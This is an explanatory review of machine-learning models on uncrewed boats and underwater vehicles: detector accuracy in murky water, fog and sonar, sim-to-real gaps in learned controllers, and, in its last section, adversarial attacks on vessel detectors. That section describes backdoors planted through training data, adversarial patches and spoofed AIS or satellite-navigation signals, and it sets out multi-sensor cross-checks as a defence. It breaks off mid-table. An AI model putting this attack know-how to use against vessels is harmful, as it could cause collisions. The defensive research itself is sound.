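For each image, the researchers divided the number of labels added or removed in the revision by the original number. An image with ten original labels, 20 additions and three removals would therefore have a correction rate of 2.3. The rate averaged 2.3 for low-visibility images and 1.2 for high-visibility ones, and 2.9 for dark images and 1.1 for bright ones. It was about four times as high for small objects as for large ones, and for crowded scenes as for sparse ones. The crowding result is partly circular, because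 the researchers used the revised labels to decide which scenes were crowded, so an image in which the revisers found many missing scallops was more likely to count as crowded.

If a visible scallop has no label, the network learns in training to treat it as background, and a correct detection in testing counts as a false alarm. The labels were worst in dark and murky images, so the scores are least reliable in the conditions where an operator most needs them.

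### Cameras above the surface

A USV's camera has to find boats and buoys at hundreds of metres, rather than scallops at two or three, so none of these figures applies to it directly. The haze formula, however, also applies to fog. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which only 5% of the original contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of one kilometre, *t* is therefore √0.05, or 0.22, at 500 metres. A hull whose contrast with the sky is 0.6 in clear air has a contrast of 0.13 at that distance and 0.28 at 250 metres. A detector's score in fog means little without the range, because a boat that is invisible at 500 metres may be obvious at 250, when the vessel has much less time to turn.

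At night the problem is noise. The random variation in a pixel grows with the square root of the light it collects, so a hundredth of the light gives a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, including the whole scene when the boat rolls. Glare can destroy information completely. When sunlight reflected from waves saturates the pixels, a white hull and the water beside it both record the maximum value, and no later processing can separate them. Fog only reduces the contrast, so processing can recover some of it.

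Whether a model detects an unfamiliar obstacle depends largely on what it has to output. A detector that draws boxes has no class for a drifting log, but a model that labels each pixel as water or obstacle may still mark the log because it doesn't look like water. For the same reason, it can mark foam, wakes or glare as obstacles, and frequent false stops would make a USV impractical. A fair benchmark for surface cameras would therefore count missed obstacles and false alarms separately, by range, light and type of obstacle.

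### What changes a sonar image

Sonar avoids most of these problems, but its images depend heavily on how the vehicle collects them. Hamoda, Rajani and Gracias (2026), in *BenthicDINO*, use a standard approximation for the brightness of a point in a side-scan image:

*I* = ρ cos θ · *L*

Here ρ is how strongly the seabed reflects sound, θ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the seabed, and *L* is the fraction of the sound that remains after travelling through the water. Only ρ describes the seabed itself.

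Suppose an AUV passes over flat sand and records a point 25 metres away in a straight line. Cos θ is the vehicle's altitude divided by that distance, so it is 0.2 at an altitude of five metres and 0.4 at ten, although the sand is the same. Shadows also get shorter as the vehicle climbs. An object half a metre tall and 20 metres off to the side casts a shadow 2.2 metres long when the sonar is at five metres and 1.1 metres long when it is at ten. Many detectors rely on shadows because they often show an object's shape better than its echo does.

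Several other things alter the image:

- **Seabed.** Gravel and rock return strong, irregular echoes that resemble small objects, and soft sediment can partly bury a target and weaken its echo, according to Zhang (2026), in *SCTD 3.0*.
- **Range.** Echoes weaken with distance, so the sonar amplifies late echoes more than early ones. The correction is seldom exact, and it leaves a gradual darkening or brightening that varies from pass to pass.
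- **Sound speed.** The software usually assumes 1,500 metres per second. If the true speed is 1,480, an object 100 metres away appears at 101.4 metres. Speed also varies with temperature, salinity and depth. This variation, called the sound-speed profile, bends the path of the sound, so an echo may not come from the straight-line direction that the software assumes.
- **Noise.** Echoes from many small surfaces interfere with one another and produce speckle, a grainy pattern across the whole image. Aubard and colleagues also list the vehicle's own noise, other sonars, marine life, and echoes that bounce off the surface or seabed before they return.
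- **Sonar model.** Manufacturers use different frequencies, beam shapes and processing, so two sonars can produce different images of the same object.

Zhang's results suggest that sonar frequency can greatly affect detection accuracy. The dataset contains over 10,000 images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from successive pulses to produce detail that doesn't fade with range. A detector trained and tested at 240 kHz reached an mAP50 of 0.708 overall and 0.981 for strongly resonating cones, a category that covers materials such as metal. One trained and tested at 450 kHz reached only 0.665 for those cones, though the higher-frequency data contained just 31 of them, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang also defines tests of detectors at the frequency they weren't trained on, which would measure the effect of the shift directly, but reports scores only for the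 same-frequency tests.

### New surveys and new rivers

The clearest measurement of how changed conditions affect detection in side-scan sonar images comes from a pipeline near Porto. In *SubPipe*, Álvarez-Tuñón, Marnet and colleagues (2024) trained two detectors on images from one AUV survey, then tested them on held-back images from that survey and on 7,900 images from another survey of the same pipeline, at the same location and with the same sonar. Their score averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, so it penalises loosely placed boxes more than mAP50 does. On the second survey, the larger detector's score fell from 98.1% to 14.9% and the smaller one's from 96.3% to 10.1%. The researchers cite differences in the sand and in the vehicle's altitude, which changed the pipeline's apparent size and its shadow.

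Accuracy did fall, but the starting figure is probably too high. The first set contains 15,404 images from about 21 minutes of survey, or 12 per second, so neighbouring images must be almost identical. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring images together when they split the data, the detectors trained on near-copies of the test images. Two surveys are also too few to determine how much of the loss came from the sand and how much from the altitude.

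*CFC26* (Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues, 2026) studies salmon at many more sites, using 4,363 clips from fixed sonars at eleven locations on nine rivers between Alaska and California. A detector finds the fish in each frame, tracking software links the detections, and the system counts fish that cross a line upstream or downstream. The error is the sum of the miscounts in both directions, divided by the true number of crossings. For each river, the researchers compared a model trained on only the other rivers with one trained on all the rivers.

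On the Mad River in California, the error was 0.80 when the river was absent from training and 0.33 when it was included. At Chemainus in British Columbia, the difference was small (0.43 compared with 0.39). At two sites on Alaska's Kenai River, where the fish are large and plentiful, errors stayed below about 0.07 with or without local training data. On the Eel River, the error was 0.80 even with local training data, probably because the fish are small and far from the sonar. Collecting more data would help a developer on the Mad but might not on the Eel, where the images may not contain enough information to find the fish.

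Total error can also hide a bias. The model with the lowest error at Chemainus missed so many fish going in the main direction that its estimate of net movement in that direction, over all the clips, was about zero. A fishery manager who needed to know net movement but chose a model by total error would have picked the one that estimated it worst.

The results come from single training runs, and some rivers have very little data (22 clips at Chemainus, 27 on the Eel), so a difference of 0.04 may be due to chance. Fixed river sonars also don't undergo the changes in altitude and heading that affect an AUV.

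Even a test on new sites can give false reassurance. The project's predecessor, *The Caltech Fish Counting Dataset* (2022), used different rivers for training and testing, and models did well on it. When the team deployed such models, they performed worse, especially at sites that differed more from the training river. The test rivers had been too similar to the training river. When annotators rechecked one part of the old dataset, they also found 55% more fish tracks than the first labels contained. Testing on a held-out site indicates how a model will perform at other sites that differ from the training site by a similar amount, so a developer who trains an AUV's model on sand but will use it over gravel learns little from testing it on a second patch of sand.

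### Artificial water types

Researchers who lack photographs from many different waters often simulate them with style transfer, in which software gives one image the colours and texture of another. Two benchmarks for underwater detectors, S-URPC2019 and S-UTDAC2020, use this method. Developers train a detector on some of the artificial water types and test it on one left out of training. The method is cheap, and the labels stay valid because the animals stay in the same place in the image. Any change in the score must come from the change in appearance.

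Image filters can change one condition at a time, but Wille and colleagues argue that this control is also a weakness. In real water, colour changes together with visibility, light, species and seabed. In their results on real photographs, detectors did best in blue water because it was usually clear. A filter that tints a murky photograph blue leaves it murky, so there is no reason to expect a detector to do better on it.

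In the salmon data, the average size of a fish in the frame varied by a factor of about 60 between locations, the number of fish per frame ranged from 0.4 to 7.7, and the sonar's range went from under six metres to nearly 50. Style transfer changes none of these, so a good score on a style-transfer benchmark is evidence that a detector tolerates new colours, but only weak evidence that it will work at a new site.

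### Why sonar data are scarce

More held-out tests would settle many of these questions, but they need labelled data from many places, and such data hardly exist for sonar. *Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) lists the public collections. One of mines has 1,170 images, one of shipwrecks has 286, and one of seafloor sediments has 434,164. But even a large collection can lack variety. The 74,437 frames in one of unexploded munitions, for example, all come from a pool.

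Collecting the data is slow and expensive. Synthetic aperture sonar needs a vehicle that holds an almost perfectly straight course, and Zhang says that a day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable images. Specialists have to label the images, because the same object can look quite different from another angle. Navies keep much of their data secret, and pipeline owners often withhold theirs for security or privacy reasons.

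Researchers tend to test sonar models on their own data. If one group reports 95% accuracy on smooth sand with an expensive sonar and another reports 80% on gravel with a cheap one, nobody can tell which model is better. Aubard and colleagues declined to rank published sonar models for this reason, and they note that sonar has no standard dataset comparable to ImageNet. Some public datasets also omit the sonar's range or the vehicle's altitude, so researchers can't sort the images by condition as Wille and colleagues did with photographs.

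### Remedies

Labelled data from the place where the model will work have produced the largest measured gain, reducing the error on the Mad River by 0.47. Data from elsewhere can also help. At Chemainus, adding clips from the other rivers to the local training data lowered the error from 0.49 to 0.39. Local data can't help on a vessel's first visit unless the vessel adapts its model during the mission, which creates problems for assurance.

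Domain generalisation aims to prepare a model for new conditions without any data from them. Song's detector, DG-YOLO, combines three techniques: augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images; adversarial training, which discourages it from relying on features that identify the water type; and invariant risk minimisation, a penalty favouring rules that work equally well in every water type. A second method blends artificial water types to create intermediate ones. Song reports large improvements over an ordinary detector, but the tests used style-transfer benchmarks, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to a real site.

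Cleaning the image first is an alternative, but the evidence for it is mixed. Song cites a detailed 2020 comparison in which restoring underwater photographs brought no clear improvement in detection, while training on degraded photographs made detectors more robust. For forward-looking sonar, Gomes and colleagues describe a study in which removing noise improved detection. Aubard and colleagues warn that such filters can also remove the faint features a detector needs, and may be too slow for a moving AUV. *Physics-Guided Self-Supervised Statistical Residual Learning for Sonar Despeckling with Improved Generalization* (2026) tested a speckle filter, without retraining, on a different type of sonar from the one it was trained on. The filter removed more speckle and kept edges sharper than a competing filter trained on the same data, but the comparison did not measure detection.

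Pretraining on unlabelled sonar images is promising because they are far easier to obtain than labelled ones. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) pretrained a network on only 1,170 sonar images, and the network matched or beat DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model, at classifying mine-like objects. However, further pretraining on sonar images could make stronger models worse.

Hamoda and colleagues pretrained a network on about a million sonar image tiles from the coast of Catalonia. They altered the tiles with artificial speckle, fading and changes in brightness, and penalised the network when its internal features depended on range or angle. They then froze the network, trained a small additional model to outline shipwrecks, and tested it on American wreck sites surveyed with a different make of sonar. The average overlap with the true outlines was 0.423, compared with 0.411 for a standard network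 called U-Net without this pretraining and 0.445 for the best of the six rivals. The gain over U-Net is small, and because the pretrained system also used a different architecture, it is unclear from this comparison how much the sonar physics contributed.

Simulated data have helped least when they replace real images entirely. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) describes an older comparison of classifiers trained on real and on partly synthetic sonar images. With one method of describing image texture, classifiers trained on real images were close to 90% accurate, while those trained on partly synthetic images were 70% accurate. With another method, the difference was only about three percentage points. Simulators have improved since then, but Zhang notes that they still simplify how sound scatters off a rough seabed or marine growth on an object, and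 how it travels along several paths at once. Zhang also notes that detectors trained only on simulated images often do poorly on real ones.

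## What happens when a learned controller meets forces it was not trained on?

The outcome depends on the force and on what the training simulator included. In field trials, learned controllers have coped with off-centre loads, extra drag and a weakened thruster, and some have steered more accurately than classical controllers. But two learned AUV controllers reached none of their waypoints after researchers added less than a kilogram to the vehicle. Another overshot its turns because its training simulator did not model a delay in the thrusters.

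A controller turns a planned course or depth into commands for thrusters and rudders. Its mistakes move the vessel and so change every decision that follows, whereas a classifier that mislabels one stored image has no effect on the next image.

### How a controller learns in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Developers usually do it in a simulator, because early attempts are close to random and a real vessel would need constant supervision to prevent accidents. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a controller for a 1.35-metre catamaran that collects floating litter by passing over it. Their set-up has four parts:

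- **State.** At each step the controller receives eight numbers: the boat's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, the distance to the target, the target's direction (as a sine and a cosine), and the last command to each of the two thrusters.
- **Action.** It outputs a command between −1 (full astern) and 1 (full ahead) for each thruster.
- **Reward.** Each step earns points for getting closer to the target and turning towards it, and loses points for using energy, taking time or leaving the desired speed range. Reaching the target earns ten points.
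- **Policy.** This is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

The simulator calculates how the commands move the boat, then returns the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the policy π to increase the expected total

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to higher totals than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. With many simulated boats running in parallel, training took about ten minutes. The researchers then put the finished network on the real boat without further training. A depth controller can learn in the same way, with depth error and vertical speed in the state, vertical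 thrust as the action and a reward for staying near the target depth.

### What simulators get wrong

Most marine simulators use some version of one equation of motion:

*M*ν̇ + *C*(ν)ν + *D*(ν)ν + *g*(η) = τ

Here ν is the vessel's velocity and rate of rotation, ν̇ is how fast these change, and η is its position and attitude. *D* represents drag, *g* weight and buoyancy, *C* the effects of moving and rotating at once, and τ the thrusters and outside forces. The mass term *M* includes "added mass", the water that a vehicle has to accelerate along with itself, which can exceed the vehicle's own mass. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) uses an added mass of 14.6 kg for vertical movement of the BlueROV2 Heavy, an 11.5 kg research vehicle.

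Each term can be wrong:

- **Drag.** The catamaran's forward drag in newtons is about 17.3 times the square of its speed in metres per second, or 4.3 N at 0.5 m/s and 17.3 N at 1 m/s. A simulator that assumes drag is proportional to speed, with a coefficient measured at 0.5 m/s, would predict only 8.6 N at the higher speed.
- **Currents.** Drag depends on speed through the water. If the catamaran makes 0.5 m/s over the ground against a current of 0.3 m/s, its drag is 11 N instead of 4.3 N. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, model current as a single velocity that varies randomly over time, which leaves out eddies smaller than the vessel.
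- **Waves.** The same simulator combines wind and waves into one randomly varying force. Real waves arrive in a rhythm that depends on the vessel's speed and heading. The field trials described below used small craft in mostly sheltered water, so they are weak evidence about how learned controllers handle ocean waves.
- **Payload.** A new sensor or a full net changes the vessel's mass, drag, buoyancy and balance.
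- **Thrusters.** Real thrusters respond late, weaken as the battery runs down and sometimes break.

Engineers call the resulting difference between performance in the simulator and on the real vessel the sim-to-real gap.

### How errors feed back

If the thrusters respond more slowly than the simulated ones did, the policy starts to counter a turn at the moment that worked in training, which is now too late, and the boat swings past its target. The boat is then turning fast away from the target while its thrusters are still adjusting, a combination that may have been rare in training. The policy's next command is therefore less reliable, and it may put the boat in a state even less like those in training.

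The best-known mathematical treatment of this problem concerns imitation learning, in which a policy copies the recorded decisions of an expert, such as a human helmsman. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

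J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *T*²ε,

where J now means total cost, π\* is the expert and *T* is the number of steps. The reasoning is short. Over the whole run, the chance of a first mistake is at most *T*ε. After that mistake the policy may be in states the expert never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*.

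For example, suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, with an error rate of one in 10,000. In a minute it takes 600 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of steps off course would be 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06. The bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. For a two-minute run, the expected number doubles to 0.12 and the bound quadruples to 144.

Some artificial problems reach this worst case, but most vessels can recover from a slightly wrong turn. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε if a single mistake adds no more than *u* to the total when the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 20, or two seconds off course, the one-minute figure is 1.2. However, ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. The researchers therefore propose running the learned policy, asking the expert what to do in those states and adding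 the answers to the training data.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as thrust does, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the controlled system is stable. Demonstrations that cover enough different states prevent this. In the robot experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors affected performance but did not fully explain it. For one kind of expert, they played a significant role only when there were as few as 100 demonstrations.

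Reinforcement learning has no expert to copy, so the *T*²ε bound does not apply to it directly. The policy trains on the consequences of its own actions, including recoveries from many of its mistakes. But it trains only under the simulator's forces, and a different force at sea can take it into states that it rarely or never reached in training.

### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Developers set a range for each uncertain quantity, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for each practice run. If θ stands for these quantities and *p* for the distribution the developers chose, they train the policy π to maximise the average of J(π, θ) over *p*. Anything not included in θ keeps the same value in every run, whether or not that value is correct.

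An early lake trial shows that varying the simulated forces during training can work well. In *How To Train Your HERON*, Richard, Aravecchia and colleagues (2021) trained a boat in simulation to follow a shoreline using a laser scanner. They varied the current from 0 to 0.4 m/s and the water density from 1,000 to 2,500 kg/m³. No lake is as dense as the top of that range, but the variation stood in for other errors in the simulator. The best version covered more than 8.2 km on a real lake without human help, including runs in rain and wind with gusts of up to 60 km/h. With extra drag, it slowed from 0.99 to 0.73 m/s but still needed no help.

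Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025), in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, varied the strength of gravity in training to imitate changes in buoyancy, but always assumed that buoyancy and weight acted through the same point. When they told the real vehicle to hold a steep pitch, it settled at slightly the wrong angle, probably because the two points on the real vehicle are slightly apart. This separation produces a turning force that varying gravity could not have reproduced in training. Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, mention another team that corrected steady errors in a learned controller with an integral term, a standard part of classical controllers that adds up past errors and strengthens the correction until the error disappears.

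Wider randomisation does not always help. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) trained policies for simulated AUVs with no payload, payloads of up to 2.5 kg or payloads of up to 5 kg, then tested them with 0, 3.5 and 7 kg. Policies trained on the widest range had the smallest position error at 7 kg, but only slightly. Those trained without a payload did about as well in the other tests. Policies trained with up to 2.5 kg had the largest angular errors in every test. Training and testing used the same simulated physics, so the study measures robustness to payload but not to errors in the simulator.

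Jiang and colleagues added a network to a learned controller to estimate a vessel's characteristics from its recent commands and movements. The same controller steered two different real vessels without retuning. Its position error was up to 58% lower than that of learned controllers without this adaptation, and it was nearly as accurate as a classical controller tuned for each vessel.

Another option is to restrict the controller to conditions that the simulator represents well. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish with a deliberately crude model of the water. The policy could only adjust a rhythmic tail movement within the range where the researchers had fitted the model to measurements. The policy worked in an outdoor pool without further tuning, and could also reach and track targets unlike those in training. However,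 the fish cannot use movements outside that range, even when they would be useful.

### An AUV with a better drag model

Roche and colleagues tested how much the simulator's drag model matters. They trained otherwise similar policies for a 25.9 kg AUV with three drag models. The simplest replaces the vehicle with a box of equivalent mass and inertia. The second uses coefficients fitted to 89 trials in which the real vehicle coasted to a stop. The third is a neural network trained on computational fluid dynamics, which calculates the flow of water around the hull. The researchers used a network because each calculation takes about 100 seconds, too long to repeat at every training step.

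In a calm part of a bay in the US Virgin Islands, each policy made five runs along three sides of a four-metre square, giving 15 identical segments per policy. The policy trained on the flow model had a median improvement of 19% in tracking error and 31% in control effort over the policy trained on the box model, and it finished segments 11% faster. The study did not test a classical controller.

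The researchers then attached 0.907 kg to the stern, about 3.5% of the vehicle's mass, and ran a similar course in a tank. They had retrained all three policies with wider randomisation, meant to cover the extra weight. The policy trained on the flow model reached all 15 waypoints, though more slowly than before, and the other two reached none. Simulation had correctly indicated that the box-model policy would have trouble, but had wrongly indicated that the policy trained on the coasting data would succeed.

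The slow coasting trials and the model's simplifying assumptions help explain why the model fitted to the real vehicle did so badly. Most of the trials were at low speed, and the model assumed that drag was proportional to speed and that movement along one axis did not affect the others. Against a separate set of flow calculations, its average force error was 27 N, compared with 18 N for the box and 8 N for the network. That comparison favours the network, which had trained on similar calculations, but the tank result supports the same conclusion.

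The tank result is striking but rests on little data, since each drag model had only one policy in the weighted test and chance differences between training runs may have contributed. A waypoint counted only if the vehicle was within both 20 cm and 25 degrees of the target pose at once, so a vehicle could score zero without being out of control. The randomisation may also have been too narrow. It varied the vehicle's volume by 2%, which changes the buoyancy by the equivalent of about 0.52 kg. Dense metal weights totalling 0.907 kg would exceed that even after allowing for the water they displace.

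### Learned and classical controllers under the same conditions

A classical controller calculates its commands from equations that engineers have written. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller uses the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vessel to predict the effects of possible command sequences over the next few seconds, applies the first command of the best sequence, and repeats the calculation. MPC also depends on an accurate model, so it too has a sim-to-real gap.

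Chin and colleagues compared four learned and six classical controllers in a simulation where training had covered all the conditions. Each controller followed a pipeline with one corner 30 times, with rocks in random places. Two learned controllers succeeded every time, with a tracking error of about 0.14 m. Five classical controllers succeeded every time, with errors of 0.21 to 0.29 m, and the sixth, MPC, succeeded in 80% of runs. The other two learned controllers succeeded in 63% and 0% of runs, though they had less training. The one that scored 0% stopped at the corner. It had the lowest tracking error of all ten, 0.055 m, because the calculation covered only the part of the route it had completed.

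In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) compared a learned controller and MPC under the same disturbance in an earlier field trial with the litter-collecting catamaran. They fixed a 4 kg weight 38 cm to the right of the boat's centre and attached a net of part-filled bottles off-centre behind it.

| Average over all targets | Learned, normal | Learned, disturbed | MPC, normal | MPC, disturbed |
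|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds per metre) | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Energy per metre (relative units) | 28.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 |
| Extra distance travelled (metres) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The learned controller was faster than MPC and took a straighter path, both with and without the disturbance. The disturbance raised its energy use by 27%, compared with 9% for MPC, but it had used less energy beforehand, so the two used almost the same amount under the disturbance. Its path became straighter under the disturbance because the drag slowed the boat and gave it more time to turn.

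Training had prepared the learned controller for much of the weight's effect. The weight moved the boat's centre of mass by about 4 cm, and in training the researchers had randomised the centre of mass by up to 10 cm and varied the resistance to turning by 100%. The MPC model had a fixed centre of mass and simplified drag, so a version that estimated the load might have done better. The learned controller did worse when a target was close and well off to one side, which requires a turn almost on the spot. It overshot, while MPC turned slowly or reversed into position.

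Tunçay and colleagues compared three learned controllers with model predictive control (MPC) in a tank while someone pulled on the vehicle's tether. The learned controllers' position errors were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.19 m, compared with 0.23 m for MPC, and their angular errors were less than half those of MPC. The pulls were made by hand and at varying times, so the controllers did not face exactly the same disturbance. The researchers say better tuning could improve the MPC.

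In the 2021 lake trial, the learned controller averaged 0.99 m/s against a target of 1 m/s and needed no interventions. A classical controller, related to model predictive control (MPC), averaged 0.83 m/s and needed 0.7 interventions per ten minutes. It did not work with a model learned only in simulation, so the team collected 100,000 samples from the real boat. The team reported results with extra drag only for the learned controller.

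### A missing thruster delay

The catamaran's trouble with tight turns could have come from its drag, its inertia or its thrusters, and the team could not tell which from the field data alone. They eventually connected an oscilloscope to the boat's control board and found that the board limited how fast the thruster commands could change, so going from full astern to full ahead took about two seconds. In the simulator, the thrusters responded immediately, and training had varied their strength without adding a delay.

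In the 2026 study, Batista and colleagues measured the effect of this omission by training one policy with the limit in the simulator and one without. They sent the boat to the same 15 targets in each of 14 conditions, for 210 field trials, and ran 210 matching trials in a second simulator. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. The study did not include a classical controller for comparison.

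The policy trained without the limit succeeded on 11 of 15 targets in the field, a rate of 0.73. The boat swung from side to side, turning about 123 degrees more than necessary, compared with 10 degrees for the policy trained with the limit, and used almost twice as much energy. When the researchers also delayed its position readings by a tenth of a second, its success rate fell to 0.60. The same delay did not affect the success rate of the policy trained with the limit. In the second simulator, which included the limit, the faulty policy had success rates of 0.93 and 0.67, so simulation could reveal the problem, but only after someone had measured the real hardware.

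The policy trained with the limit succeeded in 179 of its 180 field trials. It missed the target once, when the right thruster had lost half its power, but the boat then turned round and reached it. In the hardest condition, the boat had a right thruster weakened by 30%, an off-centre 5.2 kg payload and large errors in the target's position. It reached all 15 targets, using 67% more energy than in normal conditions.

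The policy also coped with some conditions it had not been trained on. The researchers had kept drag fixed in training, yet when they doubled the forward drag coefficient in the second simulator and added an off-centre load, the policy still reached every target. This is probably because feedback can compensate for a force without identifying it. If the boat is slow or off course, the policy's inputs show this, and it can command more thrust. A thruster delay is harder to correct because it also delays the correction.

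## How can an adversary make a vessel's models fail?

An adversary can alter the data that reach a model, the appearance of objects around the vessel, or the radio signals the vessel receives. Researchers have made all three work in tests, but with very uneven success. In one trial, a USV ran into another vessel because researchers had planted a hidden trigger in its detector's training data. Patches added digitally to images of hostile boats hid the boats from shore-camera detectors in at most 29% of attempts. The most promising defence so far is to compare several sensors, which eliminated some simulated attacks but weakened others by only about a fifth.

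### Average and worst-case error

For natural conditions such as fog, the relevant figure is the model's average loss over the inputs it will meet, E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]. Against an opponent, the worst case matters instead. If Δ is the set of changes δ within the opponent's power, the relevant figure becomes

E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)], with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ.

An adversarial perturbation is the change δ to an input that maximises the model's loss within a limit, usually written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The limit might be that no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. An opponent only needs a change that produces the wrong output, even if it doesn't maximise the loss.

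A detector can fail far more often when an adversary chooses the changes to its images than when the changes are random. Suppose there are 100 test images and 1,000 possible small changes to each. For 90 of the images, exactly one of the changes makes the detector fail. If the changes occur at random, the detector fails in 90 of 100,000 cases, or 0.09%. If an adversary can find those 90 changes, the detector fails on 90% of the images.

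### Why a small change can be enough

Take a very simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has a million pixels, every weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001, and each pixel can change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out. The typical change in the score is

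0.01 × 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.001.

An opponent who knows the sign of every weight can choose the changes so that they all move the score in the same direction:

0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1.

No pixel has changed by more than before, but the effect is a thousand times larger. A ReLU network is not linear overall, but it is linear within each region of its input space, so the same arithmetic holds approximately for small changes. This is why a detector can tolerate sensor noise in every test and still fail when an attacker calculates the change to each pixel.

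An adversary can also exploit shortcuts that a model has learned. If a network has learned to recognise mooring buoys by the quay behind them, changing the background may be enough to make it misclassify the buoys.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What the opponent changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital perturbation | Pixel values on their way to the model | The vessel's camera feed or computer, and usually the model or a similar one |
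| Physical patch | A printed pattern on an object in view | A place near the vessel's route, and a similar model to design the pattern |
| Disguise | The appearance of the opponent's own boat | None to the vessel or its model |
| False AIS message | The reported identity or position of a ship | A radio transmitter within range |
| False satellite-navigation signal | The vessel's estimate of its own position | A radio transmitter within range |

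Digital perturbations have the strongest mathematical basis but are probably the least practical attack at sea. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) point out that anyone able to alter a boat's camera feed could probably take control of the boat by simpler means. Computing a perturbation also takes time, and the camera on their USV supplied 60 frames per second. They considered physical patches one of the most likely threats, because a patch designed against one model often works against another and the attacker doesn't need to board the vessel.

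Disguise and false signals can mislead people and conventional software as well as learned models, and they don't depend on a weakness in the model. They matter here because they can corrupt a model's output, and because the same cross-checks can catch them.

### Trials at sea from Plymouth

The Plymouth team tested the camera system of Bauza, a USV that the University of Plymouth operates as an experimental platform with the Royal Navy. Operators on shore normally control the boat by satellite link. If the link fails, a learned detector partly replaces them. The boat continues if the detector finds nothing ahead and stops to wait if it finds an object, so a missed vessel can lead directly to a collision. For the riskier tests, the researchers put the same detector on a much smaller boat and controlled the throttle manually.

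One of their most effective attacks was a backdoor, a response that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The detector worked normally until a particular pattern came into view, then misclassified the vessel displaying it, even at a considerable distance. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the backdoor, because none of its images would contain the pattern. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. The researchers trained a second network to find tampered images before training the detector. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged had been tampered with. A developer could use such a filter to choose images for inspection, but not to certify a dataset as clean. The attack required access to the development computers, so ordinary security measures such as access controls and logs would have helped.

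The position of the sun affected how reliably the trigger worked. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they also made the detector worse at recognising vessels. An earlier attack that changes a single pixel had worked on small, low-resolution images but was less successful on Bauza's high-resolution pictures, where even changing 50 pixels had limited success. High resolution helps against that kind of attack because each pixel is a smaller part of the image, but it doesn't provide this protection when an opponent can change every pixel slightly.

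Bad weather can also reduce the margin an opponent has to overcome. In one image taken in rain, waves and difficult light, the detector identified a vessel with a confidence of only 0.57, and a patch lowered this below the reporting threshold of 0.3. The researchers added the patch digitally, so the result does not show that a printed one would work in the same weather. They also did not measure the separate effects of sun, salt and sea state. *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, an earlier study of attacks on vessels in their working environment, likewise found that the attacks' effects differed from those in laboratories.

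### Combining camera, radar and AIS

Opponents usually find it harder to deceive several sensors consistently than to deceive one. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built a defence on this principle and tested it on data that Bauza had recorded off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. One detector processed camera images, and two others processed the radar and AIS displays. The combined system then ran three checks on every contact:

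- **Other sensors.** Do the sensors that should detect the contact actually do so?
- **Position.** Does the contact appear in the same place, after the software converts radar positions into positions in the camera image?
- **Description.** Does the ship's size in its AIS message match its radar echo? A tanker's AIS message paired with the echo of a buoy would fail this check.

If *C*₀ is the detector's original confidence, the adjusted confidence is

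*C* = *C*₀ + Σ *s*ₖδₖ,

where *s*ₖ is +1 if the contact passes check *k* and −1 if it fails, and δₖ is an amount that the developer chooses. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1. With an adjustment of 0.3 per check, a contact with an original confidence of 0.7 falls to 0 if it fails all three.

The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one).

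| Test | Separate detectors | Combined system | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.171 | 0.121 | – |
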